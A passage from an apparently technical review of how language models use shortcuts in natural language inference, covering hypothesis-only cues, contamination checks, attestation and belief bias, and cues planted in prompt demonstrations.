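| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 27% | 15% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 26% | 37% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 29% | 33% | 37% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 17% | 32% | 30% |

With nouns removed, every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest MNLI figure and a fine-tuned RoBERTa had the highest, so the contrast between benchmarks holds for both prompted models and encoders. Model size made little difference on MNLI, where the two OLMo models were two points apart. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the difference to the benchmarks, since ANLI's writers were trying to fool a strong model and had less opportunity to use the usual cues.

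The no-premise columns complicate that account. On MNLI, all six models kept at least 20 points more without nouns than without the premise, so the hypothesis alone can't explain most of what they kept. The words left in the premise must have helped. Even without nouns, a premise can conflict with its hypothesis, as "Two are running through a" does with "The are sitting on a".

On ANLI, five of the six models did better with no premise than with a premise and hypothesis stripped of nouns, so the hypotheses evidently carry some information about the label. OLMo 3 32B's 30% corresponds to an accuracy of about 42%, close to the 42% to 43% of a classifier trained on ANLI hypotheses. GPT-4o's 37% corresponds to roughly 47%, above the classifier's accuracy. Much of ANLI comes from Wikipedia passages, so prior knowledge of some of the facts may have helped GPT-4o. Prior knowledge can certainly help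 when the evidence is missing. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions whose wording reveals almost nothing about the answer, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance with the evidence deleted.

### The exception, Grok 4.7

Grok 4.7 reasons before it answers, and users can't turn this off. When nouns were removed, it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Mistral Large 3 kept about one and a half times as much on MNLI as on ANLI, and the other six models kept about twice as much or more. Grok 4.7 was also the only one of the eight that did better on intact ANLI (77.9%) than on intact MNLI (71.8%).

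The evidence that reasoning explains Grok 4.7's result is weak. Grok 4.7 is one model, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only the first 400 items of each task, so its MNLI figure has a margin of error of about a dozen points either way. It also returns no answer scores, so its results are raw accuracies. Scoring by raw accuracy more than halved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retained share on MNLI. If Grok 4.7 also drifted towards one label, its true MNLI figure would be higher and it would be less of an exception. A fair test would run one model with its reasoning on and off.

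### Pairs that the hypothesis gives away

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for hypothesis cues more directly by training a classifier on the single words and word pairs in MNLI's training hypotheses. It labelled 54.3% of the test pairs correctly. They called those pairs easy and the rest hard. If hypothesis cues keep a model's accuracy up when other words are removed, the model should lose less accuracy on the easy pairs.

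On MNLI, three models clearly lost less on easy pairs than on hard ones when part of the input was removed. Without the premise, the difference was 18.1 points for OLMo 3 32B and 17.0 for OLMo 3 7B. Without nouns, it was 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Keeping only nouns and verbs reversed the pattern, and the three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy pairs. This condition removes function words, including "not", "no" and "never", the best-known signs of contradiction in MNLI, whereas deleting nouns leaves those words in place. The reversal is good evidence that the models use these cues. If the earlier pattern had a general cause, such as easy pairs being simpler to understand, the models would lose less on those pairs whichever words were removed.

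But these cues account for only part of the model's above-chance performance without nouns. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on intact easy pairs and 87.4% on intact hard ones, which the classifier got wrong. Without nouns, its accuracy fell by about 14 points on the easy pairs and 22 on the hard ones. It therefore kept roughly 77% of its above-chance performance on easy pairs and 60% on hard ones, both far more than the 19% it kept on ANLI.

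The split is imprecise, though. Some "easy" pairs contain no cue because the classifier got them right by luck, and some "hard" pairs contain cues that a stronger classifier would find. The classifier also can't detect word overlap between the two sentences.

The other five models fit the pattern less well on MNLI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a reliable advantage on easy pairs only when the premise was missing (7.9 points), and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 had none. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs when the nouns were removed, which is the opposite of the prediction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis have no explanation for why the hosted models differ.

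### Cues or memorised test items?

MNLI has been on the web since 2017, so a model might also answer damaged pairs correctly because it recognises them. In the scores, this would look like a shortcut, but it would have nothing to do with how people write hypotheses. If models recognise items, damage should lower accuracy less on items in their training data than on the rest, whereas if they use cues, it should lower accuracy less on items with cues, including items that no model has seen.

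Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first searched the training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact runs of 13 tokens from the test items. They found the premises of 21% of MNLI pairs, 34% of pairs in ANLI's third round, and over 70% in each of its first two rounds. They found almost no long hypotheses, only 18 of 448 in MNLI and similarly few in ANLI. Text from ANLI was therefore much more common in the training data than text from MNLI, yet the models lost far more on ANLI, which is the opposite of what simple familiarity with the text would predict.

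The researchers then compared pairs whose premise they had found with pairs whose premise they had not. Four open models, four datasets and five kinds of damage gave 80 comparisons. Seven showed a difference at the 95% level, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The average difference was less than one point.

Two weaker checks gave consistent results. Qwen3.8-27B correctly filled in a hidden word that appeared nowhere else in the item for 29% of MNLI items and for 27% to 34% of items in the three ANLI rounds. A test based on the probability a model assigns to the rarest words in a text flagged ANLI's first two rounds for OLMo 3 32B, probably because the model had been trained on the Wikipedia passages.

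These results don't rule out that the models were trained on MNLI. An exact search misses paraphrased or reformatted copies, finding a premise doesn't show that its label was there too, and for Qwen and Muse Glimmer the search covered another model's training data. The premises that were found may also differ in other ways from those that weren't. *Data Contamination* (2022) avoided that last problem by splitting a test set at random. It added one part to the pretraining text with the correct labels, trained a model on that text, and compared the model's accuracy on the two parts after fine-tuning, so any difference must come from exposure. But this requires training a model from scratch, which few groups can afford at 32 billion parameters.

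The eight-token search in *Lost in Inference* found almost no overlap between HANS and the training text, but large parts of SNLI and MNLI did overlap, most likely because their premises come from public sources. Scores on the full SNLI and MNLI test sets were hardly any higher than on the pairs without such overlap. This evidence comes mainly from the larger of the two models, with 70 billion parameters. The smaller one, with 8 billion, never scored above chance on either dataset, so its scores are of little use for testing whether overlap inflates performance.

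### New items that no model could have seen

The better test uses new items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and dropped any that shared a 13-token sequence with the OLMo 2 training text. Two models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote a hypothesis for each label. They wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's instructions and examples, and others under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept a pair only if the volunteers' labels matched the intended one and nobody had flagged a problem.

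This produced 368 pairs, of which 168 were MNLI-style, 148 were cue-free, and 52 were made from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. The table gives the retained share R for each style.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI-style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI-style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
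|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not run | not run |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. The reverse was true for all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs. Memorised test items can't explain this, since there were none to memorise. The easy-hard difference also reappeared: without nouns, the models lost 11 to 28 points less on MNLI-style pairs that the MNLI classifier got right than on those it got wrong. This difference was statistically reliable for every model except OLMo 3 32B. Grok 4.7 and the other hosted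 models showed it here, although they hadn't on MNLI without nouns.

The reversal is more convincing than the size of any single gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's four-point advantage without nouns could easily be noise with so few pairs. The eight models were also tested on the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across eight separate experiments. The styles differ in other ways too, such as the greater length of the cue-free hypotheses, which may help when only nouns and verbs remain.

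Even on the cue-free pairs, models kept 37% to 57% of their above-chance performance without nouns, compared with 14% to 29% on ANLI. Either the pairs contain cues that the instructions failed to exclude, or the remaining words are often enough to work out the relationship, as when one sentence has "running" and the other has "sitting".

The models could not have memorised the new pairs, but it is unclear where they learned the cues. The link between "never" and contradiction could come from MNLI's training set, through pretraining or instruction tuning, or from other exercises and quizzes. Five demonstrations seem to add little, since OLMo 3 32B kept 72% on MNLI with nouns missing from the test pairs, whether or not the demonstrations had nouns.

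### Using the cues when the premise is there

A model that can use a cue in the hypothesis when the premise is missing might ignore that cue when the premise is present. In normal use the premise is present, so whether the model still relies on the cue then matters more than any result with the premise missing.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested whether a fine-tuned RoBERTa uses the premise. The researchers took pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly and edited each premise to change the correct label. For instance, "Nobody is outdoors" contradicts a premise about children in a park, but follows from one about a town where everyone has gone inside. A model that relies on "Nobody" would answer "contradiction" both times. RoBERTa mostly gave the label that fit the new premise, and the researchers concluded that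 it had learned to use context despite the artifacts in its training data.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the same idea to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from demonstrations in the prompt. Its conclusion is less reassuring, because it found that models may still rely on part of the input, to an extent that depends on the task and the data.

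Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not edit premises in this way, but their results on intact pairs put some limit on how large the problem can be. The eight models scored 93% to 98% on the new cue-free pairs, so they could draw the inference without the known cues. They scored one to five points higher on the MNLI-style pairs. Cues have little room to help when scores are this close to 100%. Pairs where a cue points to the wrong label would expose reliance on it, and MNLI contains such pairs. For fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, Liu and colleagues found a 27-point gap between pairs whose cues all pointed to the right label and pairs whose cues all pointed to a wrong one. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a current prompted model.

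Another way to run the test is to change the cue and keep the label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this with records of failed AI runs. It moves a cue but not the actual error, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. In NLI, an experimenter could replace "The shop is not open" with "The shop is closed" and keep the premise the same. If a model answers "contradiction" to the first version and "neutral" to the second, the word "not" contributed to the first answer.

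### Why a low score doesn't show that a dataset is clean

In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used hypothesis-only prompting to validate a new dataset. Its 2,160 pairs cover the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries, and each pair appears in English and a local language. GPT-5.2 wrote the pairs under rules against the familiar cues, and native speakers checked them. A "normal" set has one hypothesis per label for each premise, and a "hard" set contains pairs that GPT-5.2 rewrote because earlier versions were too easy.

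Chomphooyod and colleagues gave the hypotheses without the premises to Google's Gemma 3 27B and to a version of it adapted to Southeast Asian languages. The two models had F1 scores of 77 to 88 with the premise and 21 to 29 without it. They point out that the lower scores are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing and conclude that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts.

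The comparison doesn't work, because 33.3% is an accuracy and the results are F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "neutral" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of neutral pairs that it finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The study's weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, weighted by how common the label is. A model without a premise could reasonably answer "neutral" every time. On balanced data, its accuracy would be 33.3%. Its precision for neutral would be one third and its recall 1, giving an F1 of 50%. F1 for the other two labels would be 0, so the weighted average would be 16.7%. A score of 21 to 29 is therefore higher than this constant answer would get on the normal set.

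A model could even use a cue perfectly and still land in that range. For example, if a test set has 300 pairs, 100 per label, and 15 of the contradictions contain a telltale word, a model that answers "contradiction" for those 15 and "neutral" for the rest has an accuracy of 38.3%, five points above chance, but a weighted F1 of only 26%. To tell a model that found no cues from one that used a few, the study would need to report the model's accuracy and how often it gave each answer. The hard set has unequal numbers of each label, so always giving the same answer wouldn't yield 33.3% accuracy there either.

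How the dataset was filtered makes low scores even harder to interpret. Chomphooyod and colleagues discarded or rewrote pairs that either a word-count classifier or a strong encoder labelled correctly. This removes pairs whose cues point to the right label, but it can leave pairs whose cues point to the wrong one. A model that followed those cues would score below chance.

Their other checks did find patterns. A rule that ranks hypotheses by length, labeling the longest "entailment" and the shortest "neutral", has an F1 of 39% on the normal set and 54% on the hard set. It doesn't use the premise, and it does better than either Gemma model given only the hypothesis. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the hard-set result to that set's large share of entailed pairs. A similar rule based on the words the hypothesis shares with the premise reaches 54% on the normal set and 40% on the hard set.

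More generally, a model's failure without the premise doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) also warns. In an extreme example, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) inserted one code word into each SNLI premise and another into each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. In the purest version, a classifier can't beat chance by reading one sentence, but it can get every answer right by reading both, without understanding either. A prompted model is a weaker check than a trained classifier because it may miss a cue that training would find. Showing that SEA-NLI has few hypothesis cues would at least require training a classifier on some of its hypotheses and testing it on the others.

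### When language models write the hypotheses

Language models now write many of the datasets that crowd workers used to write, and their writing has repetitive patterns of its own. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, about 134,000 pairs. The researchers then trained two classifiers on the hypotheses alone, BERT and a naive Bayes classifier that uses only the individual words.

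| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT | BERT trained on SNLI instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 80% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 85% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 88% |

Always giving the most frequent label would score about a third. All three models left much stronger cues than the crowd workers did, and GPT-4 left the strongest, even though its labels were accurate. A dataset can evidently have accurate labels and still be almost solvable without the premise. When the researchers checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 93% of SNLI's, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's. For Llama and Mistral, most of the disagreements were over pairs that were supposed to be entailed.

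The cues resemble those of the crowd workers: vague words for entailment, added detail for neutral, and an incompatible activity or a negation for contradiction. These are some of the most telling words, with the share of their occurrences that had the label in question:

| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | outdoors (97%) | friends (94%) | swimming (92%) |
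| Llama 2 70B Chat | outdoors (93%) | Someone (100%) | celebrity (92%) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | There (99%) | may (98%) | not (94%) |

The models reuse phrases far more than people do. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Some cue words, such as GPT-4's "There" and Llama's "Someone", come from the examples in the instructions.

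*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, tested how few words a classifier needs to predict the label. With only the ten most informative words, naive Bayes scored above 60% on each of the three machine-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most frequent label.

Surprisingly, BERT trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%). GPT-4 may have been trained on SNLI, or the shared instructions may produce the same patterns in any writer's hypotheses, but more consistently in GPT-4's. GPT-4 did not copy SNLI's hypotheses, since on average only about a fifth of the distinct words in a GPT-4 hypothesis and its SNLI counterpart appeared in both.

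Newer models also write hypotheses that give away the label. When Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 wrote the MNLI-style pairs for Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, the hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI labelled 65.5% of them correctly, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. Its accuracy fell to 41.9% on pairs the models wrote when asked to avoid cues to the label, so asking helps a lot. But the classifier learned only MNLI's cues and could miss others. On Mistral's hypotheses, BERT scored 65% after training on SNLI and 86% after training on Mistral's own, so a classifier trained on text from Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 might also find more cues in the pairs meant to avoid them.

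## Do models answer from what they already believe about the hypothesis?

Many models from 2023 to 2025 do, at least in part. Even a hypothesis with no give-away words can determine the answer, because the model may have learned in pretraining that the hypothesis is true.

If the premise is "George Bush resided in Texas" and the hypothesis is "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the correct label is neutral, because living in Texas doesn't make anyone a politician. But the hypothesis is true, so a model that checks only whether the hypothesis is true will answer "entailment", whatever the premise is.

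The example comes from McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They call a hypothesis "attested" if the model labels it true when asked about it alone. Attestation bias is the tendency to answer "entailment" more often for attested hypotheses, whatever the premise.

This bias differs from hypothesis-only cues such as "Nobody" in SNLI, which come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Nothing in the wording of the Bush sentence points to entailment, since the same sentence could be false with another name in it. The bias comes from world knowledge, so it should appear in any dataset about real people, places or companies, and rewriting the hypotheses in a different style would not remove it. It should matter less in SNLI, where a hypothesis such as "A man is asleep" isn't about anyone in particular.

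### Random premises

McKenna and colleagues tested two base models, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, and the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) on 1,784 sentence pairs from the Levy/Holt dataset. In half of the pairs, the first sentence entails the second. Both sentences in a pair mention the same two things but differ in the predicate, the phrase that relates them. The entailments hold in only one direction. For example, buying a company implies owning it, but not the reverse.

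The researchers asked each model whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Separately, they showed it four demonstrations followed by a premise and hypothesis, with the three NLI labels as options. They then replaced each premise's predicate with a random one that fitted the same types of names, as in the Bush example. Hardly any hypothesis follows from its altered premise, so nearly every "entailment" answer is an error.

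With random premises, GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Neither LLaMA nor PaLM had instruction tuning, so the effect evidently arises in pretraining.

Accidental entailments may explain part of the gap. McKenna and colleagues checked the random pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were actually entailed. A vague hypothesis is more likely both to be true and to follow from a random premise, so these entailments may be more common among the attested hypotheses.

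The effect on ordinary pairs can be very large. McKenna and colleagues split the original pairs by whether attestation pointed to the right or wrong label. They scored each group by the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100. RTE-1 is an early NLI dataset with longer and more varied sentences.

| Model | Levy/Holt: attestation right | Levy/Holt: attestation wrong | RTE-1: attestation right | RTE-1: attestation wrong |
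|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than chance on Levy/Holt pairs where attestation, the model's existing belief about the hypothesis, conflicted with the correct label. PaLM lost less than four points on RTE-1, so the size of the drop depends on the dataset as well as the model.

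GPT-4 showed the same weakness in a smaller test without demonstrations. Its F1 score beat the best possible score from guessing by 14.8 points when attestation matched the correct label, and by 5.6 when it didn't. For this test, the researchers determined attestation by a majority vote of the other three models, which makes the comparison rougher.

### Changing the names

Replacing the names is a cleaner test because it removes the familiar fact but keeps the predicates, and therefore the correct label. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies" entails "Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies". McKenna and colleagues tried placeholders such as "location X", real but rare names, and common names, always of the same type as the original.

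They report precision and recall. Because half the pairs are entailed, the false-alarm rate and accuracy can be calculated from those two figures. Each cell gives the hit rate (recall), then the false-alarm rate, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68/34 (67%) | 67/30 (68%) | 64/36 (64%) | 54/26 (64%) |
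| GPT-3.5 | 92/56 (68%) | 76/41 (68%) | 67/35 (66%) | 55/25 (65%) |
| PaLM-540B | 76/28 (74%) | 51/13 (69%) | 59/26 (66%) | 52/22 (65%) |

McKenna and colleagues emphasise the fall in recall, which was 37 points for GPT-3.5 with common names. They conclude that the more a model has read about an entity, the less capable it is of drawing new inferences about it. But GPT-3.5's false-alarm rate also fell by about 30 points, so its accuracy dropped by only three. The main change was that it answered "entailment" less often, as we would expect from attestation bias when the hypotheses are no longer known facts. PaLM's accuracy fell by more, about eight points, so it lost some ability to tell entailing pairs from non-entailing ones.

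### Common words and rare words

When a model has no memory of the hypothesis, it may rely on how common the words are. McKenna and colleagues found that the models favoured "entailment" when the premise's predicate was rarer than the hypothesis's. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "consists chiefly of" is much rarer than "contains". They estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books because they did not have access to all of the models' training text.

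One test combined random premises with placeholder names to keep the models' memory from affecting the result. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the premise's predicate was rarer than the hypothesis's. The effect was weaker with the real names left in.

Word frequency is a useful clue to the direction of entailment because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared pairs such as "whisper" and "talk" in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The more general words were about three times as frequent on average. A model that follows frequency will therefore often get that direction right, but only because of a regularity in vocabulary.

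### Attempts to remove the bias

Telling the model to ignore whether the statements are true doesn't work well. When McKenna and colleagues added "Ignore the veracity of these statements" to GPT-3.5's prompt, its rate of "entailment" answers with random premises fell slightly for both attested hypotheses (from 41.3% to 39.0%) and the others (from 18.8% to 17.6%).

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, tried to exploit the bias instead. They prompt a model to rewrite the premise into several attested alternatives, then query it about each resulting pair and combine the answers.

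Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, fine-tuned models on 11,000 sentence pairs, half of them entailed. They built the pairs by automatically extracting relations between predicates from news articles, such as that being assassinated in a place entails dying there, and inserting random names. In one pair, "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" entails "Steve Jobs died in London". The inference is sound even though both sentences are false, so remembering facts about Jobs doesn't help.

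The bias score is the rate of "entailment" answers for attested hypotheses minus the rate for unattested ones, measured with random premises. The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve on Levy/Holt with common names swapped in, where guessing would score about 50. "Reasoning" means the model is given demonstrations that include a written analysis, with no extra training.

| Model | Bias score: original | Bias score: reasoning | Bias score: trained | Common names: original | Common names: reasoning | Common names: trained |
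|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 26 | 15 | 8 | 61 | 57 | 69 |
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 23 | 13 | 60 | 58 | 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23 | 14 | 6 | 59 | 55 | 71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19 | 16 | 8 | 70 | 67 | 77 |

Written reasoning lowered the bias score but also made the models worse at the task, in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Training improved both the bias score and task performance here. However, Cheng and colleagues computed the bias score at a threshold where each model was right on half the pairs, so it measures how unevenly the errors fall rather than how many there are. In a separate count, every trained model still answered "entailment" for about 40% or more of the attested hypotheses paired with random premises.

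The training pairs also contain a shortcut based on word frequency. Cheng, Wang and Steedman found that the hypothesis's predicate was nearly six times as frequent as the premise's in the entailed pairs, but less than a third as frequent in the non-entailed pairs. In MNLI the difference is slight. After training on these pairs, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 74 to 85 on Levy/Holt pairs where the frequency pattern gives the right answer, but only from 62 to 63 where it gives the wrong one. None of the four models gained as much as two points on the misleading pairs. Swapping names doesn't change the predicates, so some of the improvement in the table above may come from better use of word frequency.

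### Do stronger models show less of it?

Psychologists have long studied a similar error in people, who tend to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Their experiments often use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarises several studies that found the same tendency in language models.

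Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed. They labelled each syllogism for validity and, separately, for whether its conclusion was believable. They measured belief bias as accuracy where the two labels agree (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) minus accuracy where they conflict. Twelve models were more accurate when the labels agreed, and the average gap over all 14 was 10.8 points. More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps (rank correlation −0.57).

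Much of this gap is an artefact of the test set. Half the syllogisms use nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted all the conclusions of those syllogisms as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 items where validity and believability agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that rejected every syllogism would therefore score 78% on the agreeing items and 26% on the conflicting ones, showing a "belief bias" of 52 points without using any beliefs.

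The last column shows the estimated gap that each model's preference for accepting or rejecting would produce on its own, if believability had no effect on accuracy among valid syllogisms or among invalid ones.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Reported gap | Gap from answer preference alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | +28.0 | +30 |
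| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 | −25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | +12.5 | +2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | +7.9 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | +1.4 | +1 |

Llama 3.2 3B labeled nearly everything invalid, which explains almost all of its gap. Gemma 3 27B accepted so many arguments that its gap should have been even more negative than it was, so the negative gap is not good evidence that it favors unbelievable conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's gap is better evidence that belief affects a model's answers.

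Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the best models struggle to judge plausibility, with scores of about 52%, but they never asked the models about plausibility. They scored the models' answers about validity against the believability labels, and a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51% this way.

The best models show less belief bias on this test. Four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, were right at least 99% of the time and had gaps below two points. The gaps were small partly because these models made so few errors. Beliefs are also easy to ignore when the syllogisms are short and the prompt explicitly asks whether the conclusion follows.

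There is less evidence about facts involving named entities, and it is less clear. Llama 3 70B had a lower bias score than Llama 3 8B with random premises (19 against 23) but a higher one on the original pairs (28 against 21). Nobody seems to have published the random-premise test for a 2026 frontier model.

A 2026 competition used a better-balanced set of syllogisms. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), it had 960, balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability, and ranked systems by

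Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE is the content effect, the influence of believability on the answers. If CE is in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy and an effect of two points scores only 45. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) warns that this formula can punish accurate systems for differences that may be noise in a small sample. It also reports a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small model, which became more useful when it only translated the sentences into logic and a theorem prover judged validity.

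### When background knowledge is legitimate

Using background knowledge isn't always a mistake. Someone who asks whether George Bush is a politician from Texas usually wants the true answer, regardless of what a particular document says. Even a strict inference from "was the governor of Texas" to "is a politician" requires knowing what governors are. Poddar and colleagues go further and question whether it is worth building models that reason like formal logic engines, since people don't reason that way.

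The wording of a test can also encourage models to use their beliefs. Cheng and colleagues asked, "If [premise], then [hypothesis]. Is that true or false?" In classical logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its second half is true, so "true" would be a defensible answer to the Bush example. But their demonstrations and those of McKenna and colleagues rule out this reading. One pairs the premise "Google owns YouTube" with the true hypothesis "Google bought YouTube", and the given answer is that the hypothesis doesn't follow.

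Name replacement answers the objection more fully. Given "Jan Hus was the Governor of Svaneti", a model can still use what it knows about governors, but not what it knows about Bush. A model that used only legitimate background knowledge should therefore give the same answers after the names are replaced, and the three 2023 models did not. Common names are a harsher test than placeholders because a premise such as "Elon Musk was the Governor of Paris" contradicts what the model has learned, and the model might reject the inference for that reason. Nonsense words avoid this problem if the analysis separates them from unbelievable conclusions.

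In some applications, the answer has to come from the text provided. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions from a company's HR rulebook. A model that answers with a rule from its training data could misstate the company's policy, even if that rule is common at other companies.

Other tasks require a model to set aside one fact and keep using the rest. For example, to work out that the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy if it stood in Rome, a model must ignore where the tower actually is but remember where Rome is. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that strong models can struggle with questions of this kind, and that simple fine-tuning is not always enough to fix the problem.

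## Can the examples in a prompt teach a shortcut?

Examples in a prompt can teach a shortcut, at least to language models released up to 2023. When all the demonstrations with one label contained the same irrelevant word or sentence, several models gave that label to test items that also contained it, even though the label was wrong. The clearest results come from sentiment classification. The effect is less consistent on NLI, where most of the demonstrations designed to mislead GPT-4 made it more accurate.

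A model's preference for the word "Yes" or for familiar facts comes from its training. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls such preferences "instinctive" shortcuts, and it calls a shortcut "acquired" if the model picks it up from the examples in the prompt.

### How to plant a cue

The experimenter picks a feature that doesn't settle the label and puts it only in demonstrations with one particular label. The test items then break the pairing, because they have the feature but a different correct label. In this small NLI prompt, "not" in the hypothesis always goes with non-entailment, until the last pair:

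```
Premise: A man is playing a guitar on a stage.
Hypothesis: A man is making music.
Label: entailment

Premise: The shop is open until nine.
Hypothesis: The shop is not open at eight.
Label: non-entailment

Premise: Three children are swimming in a lake.
Hypothesis: Some children are in the water.
Label: entailment

Premise: Maria passed the exam.
Hypothesis: Maria did not pass the exam.
Label: non-entailment

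Premise: The train was cancelled.
Hypothesis: The train did not run.
Label:
```

All four demonstrations have correct labels. A model that compares the last two sentences should answer "entailment", since a cancelled train doesn't run, but one that has learned the rule about "not" will answer "non-entailment".

For comparison, the experimenter needs a clean prompt without the pairing. Here the second and fourth hypotheses could become "The shop is closed at eight" and "Maria failed the exam", with the same labels. The effect of the cue is then

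drop = accuracy with clean demonstrations − accuracy with planted demonstrations,

where both accuracies come from test items that break the pairing. One more check is necessary, because all of those items have the same correct label in this example. A model that had merely become more inclined to answer "non-entailment" would also show a drop. But it would do worse on entailed pairs without "not" as well, and a model following the planted rule would not.

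### Words and sentences that mean nothing for the task

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on six base models: two sizes of GPT-2 and four models from Meta's OPT family with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They left out NLI because prompted models did poorly on it. In their main tests, the models labelled three sets of film and product reviews as positive or negative, and one set of social media posts as offensive or not.

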